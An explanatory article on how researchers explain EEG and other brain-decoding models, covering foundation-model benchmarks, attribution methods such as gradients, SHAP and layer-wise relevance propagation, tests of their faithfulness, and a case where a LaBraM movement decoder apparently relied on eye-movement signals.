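# Explaining how AI models decode brain data, and what the explanations do for accountability and trust

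## Brain decoders and what it means to explain one

A brain decoder is a computer model that takes recorded brain activity and outputs what it stands for, such as a diagnosis, a stage of sleep, or the movement or sentence that a paralysed person is attempting. Early decoders used features that researchers chose by hand, such as the strength of a rhythm at one electrode. Later ones used neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. Many of the newest decoders are foundation models, which are large networks that developers pretrain on many hours of unlabelled recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. Nobody can tell why such a network gave a particular output just by reading the numbers inside it. Explaining a decoder means finding the reason by other means and putting it in a form that someone can use.

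### What the recordings contain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are mostly smaller than a tenth of a millivolt, but EEG tracks them from one millisecond to the next, and the equipment is cheap and portable. Its spatial resolution is poor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG-FM-Compass*, a survey and benchmark of EEG foundation models, that the skull and scalp weaken and blur the signal, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area. Electrodes also pick up artifacts, which are signals from the eyes, muscles or heart.

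Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields around the same electrical currents, with sensors outside the head. The skull distorts these fields much less than it distorts voltages. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve-cell activity, in blocks a few millimetres wide and with a delay of several seconds. Implanted electrodes sit on the surface of the brain or inside it, close enough to record small groups of cells or even single ones. They give the cleanest signal, but they require surgery, so the recordings come from few people.

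A decoder can take any of these as input, and somebody may act on its output. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting the recorded brain activity from a stimulus such as a picture or a spoken story, which helps scientists study what a brain region responds to. Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) test only decoders in *NeuralBench* and note that most earlier competitions in the field were about encoding.

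### One recording, from electrode to label

LaBraM, an EEG foundation model, is a concrete example of what there is to explain. In *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024) tested it on ten-second samples from 23 electrodes, taken from a large hospital collection. Software first filters out slow drifts, very fast activity and mains hum, and resamples each channel at 200 measurements a second. It then cuts each channel into one-second patches, so each sample becomes 230 patches of 200 numbers each.

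A small network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. It then adds two more vectors that mark which electrode the patch came from and which second it covers. The results are the model's tokens, the counterpart of words in a language model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then updates each token using all the others.

Pretraining needs a prediction target but no labels. Jiang and colleagues first train a separate tokenizer around a codebook, a fixed list of reference vectors. The tokenizer replaces each patch with the codebook entry closest in direction to the patch's own vector, and a second network has to rebuild the strength and phase of every frequency in the patch from those entries alone. Training did not converge when they tried to rebuild the raw waveform instead. The chosen entry serves as the patch's code. The program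 then hides a random share of the patches, replaces each with the same placeholder, and trains the transformer to predict the missing codes from the visible patches. The loss, the number that training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct code, summed over the hidden patches. To lower it, the network has to learn regularities in how brain signals continue over time and vary together across the scalp.

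Developers use labels only in the last stage, fine-tuning. They average the 230 output vectors into one, add a small classifier, and continue training on recordings already marked as normal or abnormal. On this task, the smallest LaBraM, which has 5.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), reached an AUROC of 0.902, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BIOT, the best earlier model in the comparison, reached 0.882. Nobody wrote down what an abnormal recording looks like at any stage, and whatever criterion the network applies is spread across those 5.8 million parameters.

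Other models follow the same outline but change the parts. CBraMod and REVE drop the codebook and reconstruct the hidden waveform directly. *CBraMod* (2024) describes a "criss-cross" transformer that processes relations between electrodes and relations over time in parallel. *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) repeats REVE's training recipe from scratch on a new collection of recordings. The recipe hides 55 per cent of each ten-second sample. The sizes and hours below come from Liu and colleagues.

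| Model | Parameters | Pretraining recordings | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT (2023) | 3.2 million | 58,021 hours of EEG and heart recordings | Turns each channel into tokens separately, so it tolerates missing electrodes |
| LaBraM (2024) | 5.8, 46 or 369 million | 2,500 hours | Predicts codebook entries for the hidden patches |
| CBraMod (2024) | 4.0 million | 27,062 hours | Rebuilds hidden waveforms with a criss-cross transformer |
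| REVE (2025) | 12, 69 or 408 million | 61,415 hours | Takes in the physical position of each electrode, so it can work with unfamiliar layouts |

### Large models against small ones

Benchmarks published in 2026 differ on how much this pretraining helps. Liu and colleagues compared 12 foundation models with 8 specialist methods, each trained only on the data for its task, across 13 datasets. EEGNet, a specialist network with about 2,000 parameters, ranked first more often than any other model. CBraMod had the best average rank, but its lead over EEGNet was not statistically significant. Banville and colleagues tested models on 36 EEG tasks and included REVE, which Liu and colleagues had left out. REVE, LaBraM and a third foundation model called LUNA ranked highest, though only marginally ahead of the specialists. When the models were ranked on all 94 datasets instead of one per task, a specialist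 network with 150,000 parameters replaced LUNA in third place.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, report better results for foundation models. They compared 30 of them with 25 strong baselines on 57 tasks, and the foundation models won on most tasks. Pretraining also beat training the same architecture from scratch, by a margin that grew with the amount of labelled data. Liu and colleagues similarly found that specialist models won most often when each model had only a little data from one person to learn from, and were about level with foundation models when the fine-tuning data came from many people. These findings count against the usual argument that foundation models help most where labels are scarce. Both teams also found that larger foundation models are not reliably better.

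Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) froze 23 published model configurations, trained only a small classifier on top of each, and compared it with a copy of the same network whose weights were still random. They measured performance with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement with the correct labels and 1 for perfect agreement. Pretraining added 0.162 for sleep staging, 0.105 for clinical classification, 0.029 for imagined movement, and nothing for event-related potentials, the brief responses that follow an event such as a flash. When both classifiers also received standard handcrafted features, the average gain fell from 0.070 to 0.002. Freezing the network is a severe test because most users fine-tune, but in a check on the 69-million-parameter REVE, the model did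 no better than EEGNet on imagined movement or event-related potentials even after fine-tuning. A clinic that chose the large model for those tasks would have a network that is far harder to inspect and no more accurate.

### What "why" can mean

If the fine-tuned network labels a ten-second sample abnormal, a neurologist may want to know which electrodes, seconds and frequencies mattered. Attribution methods give a score to each part of the input, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over an outline of the head. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, made such maps for EEGNet and five foundation models. On movement tasks, the high scores were often over the middle of the head, near the areas that control movement, and on a task with visual flashes they were over the back, near the visual areas. For one imagined-movement dataset, EEGNet, LaBraM and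 a model called NeuroRVQ also had high scores at the front, a pattern that eye movements could produce.

A developer who asks why may instead want to know what the network represents internally and which of those representations it uses. A map of electrodes cannot show this, because one electrode picks up rhythms, spikes and muscle twitches at once. Researchers therefore train probes, which are simple models that predict a given property from the network's internal activity. Širca and colleagues trained probes at successive depths of REVE and NeuroRVQ and found that the early layers already held information about the task, while fine-tuning mainly changed the later ones. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network relies on it, researchers remove the property from the internal activity and see whether performance falls, a method called erasure.

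Maye-Lasserre and colleagues investigated the same question by scrambling the waveforms in the pretraining data. They preserved only the strength of each frequency in each channel and how the channels' frequencies related to one another. A small REVE pretrained on this data did as well on six real tasks as one pretrained on real EEG (κ of 0.349 against 0.347). Masked pretraining of this kind seems to need little beyond the statistics of rhythms. A heatmap of a single recording would not have revealed this, because it concerns what the model has learned in general.

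The question may instead be what in the patient's brain produced the signal. Even complete knowledge of the decoder would not answer that. The skull blurs the signal, so a cluster of electrodes that are important to the decoder does not mark where the activity arose. A decoder can even depend heavily on an electrode that records only noise, because subtracting that noise cleans up the signal from neighbouring electrodes. Activity that reliably accompanies a disease also need not be part of its cause. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience* that separating correlation from mechanism takes causal inference and intervention. A related question is whether an encoding model that predicts brain activity well also helps to explain the brain. The researchers Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated this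 in a neuroscience journal in November 2026, and The Transmitter covered the exchange in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

### Faithful, plausible, trusted

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and plausible if it agrees with what experts expect. For example, a decoder of imagined hand movement might actually rely on the person's glances towards a cue on the screen. A heatmap highlighting the motor areas would then be plausible but not faithful. A heatmap highlighting the forehead would be more useful, even though experts would not expect it, because it would expose a shortcut. A shortcut is a signal that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect.

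Experts can judge a heatmap's plausibility by looking at it, but testing its faithfulness takes an experiment. Širca and colleagues call their maps a plausibility test, "necessary but not sufficient evidence of trustworthy decoding". "Necessary" may be too strong, since a decoder could pick up a genuine brain signal that nobody had expected. The researchers also set the electrodes over the task-related region to zero, and accuracy fell for every model on average. Part of that fall came from the zeros, however. One model, BrainOmni, lost 12.0 percentage points when the electrodes were set to zero and only 3.8 when they were removed from the input. Interventions can therefore mislead too, and attribution methods have their own failures, which show up when researchers test them on problems with a known answer.

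Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces*, describe a "trust gap" that opaque models create in medicine, and present explanations as a way to close it. But more trust helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The smallest LaBraM had a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent in telling abnormal recordings from normal ones, so in a hundred samples, half of them normal, it would mislabel about 19. If a reader accepted 70 per cent of its labels without explanations and 90 per cent with heatmaps, whether the labels were right or wrong, the heatmaps would increase trust but also raise the number of errors accepted from about 13 to 17. Asking people only whether they trust a system would miss this, so studies have to count acceptance separately for correct and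 incorrect outputs.

### Who wants an explanation

Up to 2023, explanations of brain decoders mostly served the people who built them. Rajpura and colleagues reviewed 84 studies and found that the most common motive was to check whether the features a model had learned made sense to a neurophysiologist, followed by improving and debugging the model. The explanations were usually maps over the head. They note that explaining a decision to a data scientist is a different task from explaining it to a neuroscientist or a patient.

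A developer wants to find shortcuts before the model leaves the laboratory, and can spend weeks on probes and erasure. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none here, because it ends the search too early. A clinician has to decide whether to accept the label for a single recording, usually within minutes. To tell correct labels from mistaken ones, a comparison with similar recordings or a plain statement of uncertainty may help more than a heatmap. A patient who speaks or moves through a decoder worries about whether the output is what they meant, and how to stop or correct it when it is not. Rajpura and colleagues add that users should hear plainly what a system does not do, since measuring the size of a brain response is not mind reading.

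Regulators and people who want to contest a decision are concerned with accountability, which means that someone must answer for an output, justify it and remedy any harm it causes. A regulator needs evidence that holds across many recordings and patients, which a single heatmap cannot provide. Someone who challenges a diagnosis needs the reasons for that particular diagnosis and a person with the power to change it. A faithful explanation can supply the justification, but hospital procedure, contracts and law determine who must answer for the output and who must remedy the harm.

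## Checking explanations against known answers

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer. The simplest case is a linear decoder, which multiplies each channel by a fixed weight and adds the results. Anyone can see how it reaches its output, but its weights can still mislead people about the brain.

### A decoder with two channels

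Suppose channel 1 records a brain signal s together with some noise d, such as the heartbeat, while channel 2 records the noise alone. The signal and the noise are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, which cancels the noise:

output = 1 × (s + d) − 1 × d = s

A decoder with weights (1, −1) subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1, although it carries none of the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn against reading a map of decoder weights as a map of brain activity. In another of their examples, only channel 1 differs on average between two conditions, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel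 2 alone has 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. A channel that carries the signal can also have a small weight. A surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that needed to be removed.

Haufe and colleagues derive a correction. The weights w turn the recording x into the output y. Finding where the signal appears in the recording takes a model that runs the other way:

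x = a·y + e

Here a is the pattern, a list of numbers for how strongly each channel reflects the output, and e is the rest of the recording. The derivation assumes that e is uncorrelated with y, so everything in the recording that varies linearly with the output counts towards the pattern. Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives Cov(x, y) = a·Var(y). Because y is the weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, y) also equals Σw, where Σ is the matrix of the channels' variances and covariances. Therefore:

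a = Σw / Var(y)

In the two-channel example, channel 1 has a variance of 2 and channel 2 has a variance of 1. Their covariance is 1, because they share the noise. Multiplying these values by the weights gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for channel 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for channel 2. The output is the signal itself, which has a variance of 1, so dividing by that variance gives the pattern (1, 0).

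The weights describe the model correctly but give a wrong picture of the brain. If channel 2 came loose and recorded only zeros, the output would become s + d, and its correlation with the signal would fall from 1 to 0.71. The decoder therefore depends on channel 2, and a faithful explanation has to include it. The pattern shows where the signal is but describes the decoder poorly. For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label, which researchers could calculate without any decoder. The weights and the pattern are proportional to each other only if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is almost never true of neighbouring electrodes.

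Researchers still use the correction, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026), for example, applies it to MEG decoders. However, the formula is exact only for linear models, and Haufe and colleagues point out that nonlinear ones raise the same difficulty. Researchers can calculate the covariance between each electrode's voltage and the output of any network, but the result is often uninformative. If a network detects the strength of a rhythm, for instance, the covariance is close to zero at every electrode, because the voltage swings equally far above and below zero whether the rhythm is strong or weak.

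### Four ways to score the inputs of a network

A neural network has no single weight for each input, so researchers usually calculate attributions separately for each recording. One of the oldest methods is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the network's score for a label and x is one input value. It measures how much the score changes per unit change in that input, for very small changes. For a linear decoder, the gradient is the weight, so it is the same for every recording.

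Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. In the two-channel example, when s is 1 and d is 2, the channels read 3 and 2 and the output is 1. The attributions are 3 and −2, which add up to the output. Perturbation changes part of the input and runs the network again. Setting channel 1 to zero lowers the output by 3, from 1 to −2, and setting channel 2 to zero raises it by 2, from 1 to 3.

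SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds an input to every possible subset S of the other inputs and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in output:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, f is the network's output, and the sum runs over all subsets. With 19 electrodes there are 524,288 combinations of present and absent electrodes, so programs estimate the average from a sample. They must also fill in values for the absent electrodes, such as zeros or typical readings, and the result depends on that choice.

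The methods differ most when a network is nonlinear. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes each pick up the same spike with a strength of 1, and the network adds the two strengths but caps the total at 1.

| Method | What it computes | Noise-cancelling decoder, channels at 3 and 2 | Two electrodes with the same spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per small change in the input | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
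| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the input's value | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Perturbation | Fall in output when the input becomes zero | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| SHAP | Average change from adding the input to every subset of the others | 3 and −2 | ½ and ½ |

In the spike example, a small change at either electrode has no effect because the total is already above the cap, and removing one electrode has no effect because the other is enough. The zeros are correct, but they would lead a reader to think the network had ignored the spike. Integrated gradients avoid this. They average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a recording of zeros, to the actual recording, then multiply by the difference between the two. They also give each electrode ½. In the noise-cancelling example, all four methods give a large score to the channel that contains no signal.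 More sophisticated attribution methods do not solve the problem Haufe and colleagues described, because they also describe the model.

### Simulated recordings

Nobody knows exactly which parts of a real EEG recording contain the signal of interest. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) therefore simulated recordings for *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*. Their software placed a source at a chosen point in the brain, used a realistic model of the head to calculate what 62 electrodes would pick up from it, and added noise. They trained small convolutional networks on three tasks. One was to distinguish brief deflections that differed in timing, direction or origin. Another was to distinguish bursts in four frequency bands, and the third was to distinguish sources in the left half of the brain from those in the right.

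They then applied twelve heatmap methods and measured the share of total attribution that fell on the simulated signal. For the left–right task, they measured how similar each heatmap was to the true scalp map, because every electrode picks up some of the signal.

They also ran two randomisation tests taken from research on image classifiers. They recalculated the heatmaps after replacing the network's weights with random numbers and, separately, after randomising the labels. Both tests remove the link between the recordings and the right answers, so a heatmap that hardly changes cannot be showing what the original network had learned.

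The plain gradient failed both tests. It often located the signal well, but its heatmaps looked much the same after randomisation. This matters because the gradient was the most common method in the 33 studies the researchers found when they searched for work explaining EEG networks. Six other methods had similar failures. Gradient times input, DeepLift (which measures changes from a baseline recording) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer) located the signal well, and their heatmaps changed after randomisation. GradCAM's heatmaps also changed, but they blurred the timing because GradCAM calculates its scores in a late layer with coarse time resolution. GradCAM also deteriorated faster than the other methods in heavy noise.

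The plain gradient had passed the same randomisation tests on images, so a method's record in one field is weak evidence of how well it works in another. Passing also means little by itself, because a heatmap of random dots would look different every time and therefore pass.

A less obvious weakness of simulation is that the researchers knew where the signal was, but not which electrodes the network used. In the two-channel example, a perfectly faithful gradient map puts half of its score on channel 2, and this kind of scoring would count that half as an error. On the left–right task, gradient times input, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation matched the true map less closely than GradCAM did. The comparison cannot show whether these three methods were less accurate or correctly picked out electrodes that the network used to cancel noise.

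### Deleting what a heatmap highlights

Researchers can always measure how a network responds to a changed input, even with real recordings. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used this to test seven explanation methods in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*. They applied the methods to EEGNet and another small network, with recordings of imagined movement, reactions to errors, and drowsy driving. In one test, they set a short stretch of one channel to zero, repeated this 100 times at random positions, and checked whether the change in output matched the total attribution for that stretch. In the other, they deleted the points with the highest attributions first and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. They compared every method with heatmaps of random numbers.

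Attributions from gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation had median correlations with the change in output of between 0.4 and 1. Deleting less than a tenth of the data, in order of attribution, brought the probability of the predicted label below 0.2. The plain gradient and two related methods had median correlations around zero in most conditions and usually did no better than random numbers.

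Cui and colleagues partly explain the result with a linear model, in which setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the input. Gradient times input computes this product, while the gradient alone gives only the weight. The test therefore favours methods that measure contribution relative to zero. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and because this study used its absolute value, it could not predict whether a deletion would raise or lower the output. The result doesn't show that the gradient is a poor measure of sensitivity, but it does show that it is the wrong tool for finding what contributed to a decision, which is how EEG researchers often use it.

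Even the better methods were unreliable for individual recordings. On imagined movement, with the longest deleted stretches, the correlations ranged from 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet but from 0.2 to 0.8 for the other network. For one recording, the two networks had similar-looking heatmaps. For EEGNet, deleting the highlighted 7 per cent of the data lowered the probability of its label from 0.5 to 0. For the other network, deleting the channel with the highest attribution raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98. A reader could not have told from the heatmaps which one to reject. Cui and colleagues recommend printing the test results for each recording under its heatmap.

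### Tests on foundation models

Both 2023 studies used small convolutional networks. Foundation models such as LaBraM divide a recording into tokens and mix them repeatedly, so a method that works on EEGNet may fail on these larger models. Širca and colleagues used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers, but it gave unusable maps for two of their models, NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni. In NeuroRVQ, the method divided by numbers close to zero, and the scores grew about a hundredfold in each of the model's 12 blocks. The researchers used gradient times input for NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni instead.

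Širca and colleagues checked the substitute, gradient times input, by also calculating it for EEGNet, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, where it agreed with relevance propagation. This supports the substitute in general, but the two models that needed it had no usable second map for comparison. The team did not run its own randomisation tests and relied on those of Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, which did not include a transformer.

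Each map is an average over recordings that the model labelled correctly and with a confidence in the top quarter, so the maps can't show a clinician what a mistaken label looks like. They also ignore whether an electrode counted for or against the label. Within these limits, many but not all of the maps were plausible. For seizure detection, only CBraMod's map had a clear focus, which was over the temples. The maps for REVE and BrainOmni were diffuse for the task of telling open eyes from closed ones. BrainOmni's maps were the most spread out overall, possibly because it compresses the electrodes into a smaller set of hidden sources before its transformer processes them.

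To test more than plausibility, the researchers chose two groups of electrodes for each task: a task region, where neuroscience predicts the signal, and a control region elsewhere. They disturbed each region in recordings the models had not seen and measured how much balanced accuracy fell. The table gives the average loss over eight datasets, in percentage points. EEGNet and CBraMod need a fixed set of electrodes, so the researchers could not remove any from their input.

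| Model | Control region set to zero | Task region set to zero | Task region removed | Strong noise added to task region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 4.3 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| NeuroRVQ | 5.0 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| REVE | 3.3 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| BrainOmni | 5.9 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| EEGNet | 2.9 | 12.4 | – | 7.2 |
| CBraMod | 8.2 | 15.4 | – | 11.3 |

Zeroing the task region lowered every model's score more than zeroing the control region did. The difference was clearest for executed movements, where the models lost 23.5 to 32.3 points without the task region and at most 9.7 without the control region. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it comes from an intervention.

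Some results did not follow the averages. CBraMod lost 19.3 points on the open-or-closed-eyes task whichever region was missing. On the memory task, where chance was 50 per cent, no model scored above 60.3 per cent, so accuracy had little room to fall. In seizure detection, which had only 14 patients, adding noise to the task region raised EEGNet's accuracy by 10.9 points.

Part of the loss also comes from the zeros themselves. BrainOmni's losses are much smaller when electrodes are absent or noisy, which confirms this. A flat line is unlike anything in normal training recordings. Perturbation and SHAP have this problem whenever they use zeros for missing data.

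Zeros cause another problem for gradient times input, which by definition gives any zeroed electrode a score of zero. Širca and colleagues therefore made a further set of maps after replacing the signals in the task region with noise of a similar strength. On the movement tasks, the attributions moved to neighbouring electrodes, as they should if those electrodes carry some of the same signal. On the task with visual flashes, the attributions stayed concentrated at the back of the head, although the electrodes in the middle of that area now contained only noise. Nearby electrodes may still have carried the response, or the maps may have been highlighting noise, and averaged maps of the most confidently classified recordings cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

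Results on two datasets did not match the expected anatomy. On one set of imagined movements, all six models lost more performance without the control region than without the task region, and three of the six did so on executed movements from the same source. The control region included electrodes at the front of the head, and earlier research had found signals from eye movements in these recordings. Širca and colleagues therefore left both datasets out of their heatmaps. This kept out known contamination, but it also removed the best opportunity to see whether the heatmaps would have revealed it.

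*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, September 2026) tested attributions on foundation models electrode by electrode. The study replaced one channel at a time with its average value and ranked the channels by how far the model's output fell. It then compared this ranking with the ranking by attribution, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study used six attribution methods on five models, and one of the tasks was telling normal from abnormal hospital recordings, as in the LaBraM example.

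For abnormal recordings, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.98 for CBraMod, 0.55 for LaBraM and 0.09 for BIOT. For normal ones, the correlations were 0.71, −0.15 and −0.35. SHAP did well for CBraMod (0.96 and 0.69) and poorly for LaBraM (0.36 and 0.23). If a neurologist used an integrated gradients heatmap to see why LaBraM labelled a recording normal, the ranking of electrodes would have no positive correlation with the effect of removing them. Ma and Wang list only one subject per class for this task, so the exact numbers may not hold for other patients. They conclude that no method is best for every model and task.

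They suggest that low scores may come from models that had not learned the task well. Redundancy is another possible cause. If several electrodes carry the same information, masking any one of them has little effect, so ranking them by effect gives a mostly random order, even if the attributions are sound.

Attributions over time were less reliable than those over electrodes. For a type of epileptic discharge, SHAP ranked the recording's segments perfectly for the model EEGMamba, while perturbation had a correlation of −0.4. But there were only five segments, so a random ordering would match perfectly one time in 120.

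### What a passed test establishes

The noise-cancelling decoder's gradient-times-input attributions pass every test of faithfulness described here, yet they give a large score to a channel without any brain signal. They would change if someone randomised the weights, and they predict exactly what happens when a channel is set to zero. Passing these tests is evidence that the scores describe the model, but not evidence about where in the brain a disease or an intention arises. A developer who wants to know that needs the pattern correction or a separate study of the recordings.

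Passing the check also doesn't show what the network detected at an electrode. Širca and colleagues acknowledge that neither their maps nor their interventions identify the features behind a prediction. The control region helps only if researchers know in advance where an artifact would appear, and only if that place is away from the task region. Muscle activity over the temples, for example, would look like a plausible seizure signal.

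Finally, a passed test counts only for the method, model and kind of recording tested. The good results for integrated gradients on CBraMod do not carry over to LaBraM, and good average results do not hold for every patient. A clinic that displays heatmaps would have to test its own model and, as Cui and colleagues recommend, check each map. Checking a map takes little extra computing, since the software only has to delete the highlighted data and run the model again. If the model then becomes more confident in its label, the clinician has good reason to ignore the map. If nothing changes, the map may be wrong, or a neighbouring electrode may carry the same signal, so the software should also try deleting the data from neighbouring electrodes together.

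## An imagined-movement decoder that relied on eye movements

Širca and colleagues excluded two sets of movement recordings from their heatmaps because eye movements had contaminated the recordings. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) trained the LaBraM model on recordings from the same source and mapped which electrodes its decisions depended on. They concluded that the model relied on signals related to eye movement. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture. Researchers now use the name for models that get their answers from a shortcut.

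### Dividing a score among the inputs

The study used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's output score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. Suppose an artificial neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, with weights of 3 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products:

2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 6 − 1 = 5

If 5 is the network's final score, the first input has a relevance of 6 and the second has a relevance of −1. The first raised the score, the second lowered it, and together they account for all of it. Deeper in the network, a neuron's relevance can differ from its output, but the rule divides it in the same proportions:

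Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ / Σ xₖwₖ) × R

Here xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight, R is the neuron's relevance, and the sum runs over all the neuron's inputs. With a relevance of 10, the inputs would receive 12 and −2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from each of them. The program repeats this until it reaches the recording. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems* (2022) calls conservation.

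The division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, a relevance of 5 is split into 300 and −295. A problem of this kind ruined the NeuroRVQ maps of Širca and colleagues. One remedy is to add a small number to the denominator. Another is to increase the positive weights by a quarter before dividing, as Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did in LaBraM's early layers. In this example, the contributions become 7.5 and −5.9, and the relevances shrink to about 23 and −18.

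Transformers need further rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the recording. The network updates each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and it calculates the weights from the tokens too. If the two quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) restored conservation by treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the content of the tokens.

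The attention-aware version of LRP gives each quantity half, so each gets 3. It then uses a linear approximation to trace the attention weight's half back through the softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1. An electrode can therefore receive relevance for directing attention to another electrode as well as for its own signal. However, the equal split is a convention, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that LRP's results can differ from the effect of removing inputs one at a time.

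### Finding the heartbeat

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues first tried the method on a task with a known answer. Each heartbeat produces an electric field that reaches the scalp, most strongly at the electrodes closest to the heart. They used recordings from 41 people who watched virtual-reality scenes while wearing 64 scalp electrodes and a heart monitor. For each of the 800 time points in a four-second window, LaBraM had to predict whether a heartbeat was at its peak.

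The model's balanced accuracy was 75 per cent, where chance is 50. Peaks are rare, so its F1 score of 0.17 implies that about nine in ten of the time points it marked were false alarms. Even so, the heatmaps were clear, with relevance concentrated at Iz in all five training runs. Iz is an electrode low on the back of the head and the nearest one to the heart.

This is good evidence that the method can find a single important electrode in LaBraM. Movement decoders may combine many electrodes, so the researchers also ran a deletion test on their best left/right fist decoder. They replaced the ten most relevant electrodes, one after another, with a constant value and measured how much the model's score weakened on average. The average was 0.80 for LRP, 0.34 for gradient times input and 0.05 for a random order. It fell to 0.39 when they used one averaged LRP map to choose the order for every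 recording. Averaged maps, which are the ones the researchers mostly interpret, therefore describe individual decisions much less well than maps made for each recording.

### Left fist or right fist

The movement recordings come from a public collection described in *EEG Motor Movement/Imagery Dataset* (Schalk, 2009). A target appeared on the left or right of a screen. The participant opened and closed the fist on that side, or only imagined doing so, until the target disappeared. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used 106 of the 109 participants and tested each decoder on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

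They trained LaBraM five times in each of three ways: fine-tuning the whole pretrained model, freezing it and training only a classifier on top, and training the same architecture from scratch. They compared these with a classical method, common spatial patterns, which finds weighted combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs between the two classes. The table gives the average balanced accuracy in per cent, including results for two emotion tasks from the virtual-reality study.

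| Decoder | Left or right fist | High or low arousal | Positive or negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM, fine-tuned | 62.5 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| LaBraM, from scratch | 51.0 | 55.6 | 54.7 |
| LaBraM, frozen | 50.2 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Common spatial patterns | 57.6 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The 62.5 per cent is an average of five fine-tuned runs with very different results. Two exceeded 70 per cent, while the other three did about as badly as the frozen and from-scratch models. All five used the same data and settings and differed only in random details of training.

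If a decoder uses the brain's preparation for a hand movement, the relevance should lie over the motor area on the opposite side of the head from the hand. *Mutual Information-driven Subject-invariant and Class-relevant Deep Representation Learning in BCI* (2019), an earlier LRP study, found this pattern in other networks. LaBraM's maps looked different, with relevance mostly at the electrodes just above the eyes in the failed runs and mainly on one side of the head, towards the temple, in the two successful runs. Across all 15 runs, relevance at FT7, an electrode near the left temple, rose with test accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.83).

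### How the target could teach a shortcut

The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back. When both eyes turn left, the voltage rises at electrodes on the left side of the face and falls on the right. People tend to look at a target that appears to one side, and in these recordings the target was always on the same side as the correct fist. A decoder could therefore identify the correct fist from gaze direction without detecting anything about the hand.

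The researchers' preprocessing would not have prevented this, because it kept frequencies from 0.1 to 75 hertz, and *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) reports that most of the power of blinks is below about 7 hertz. The collection also has no eye-tracking channel, so nobody can check where the participants looked.

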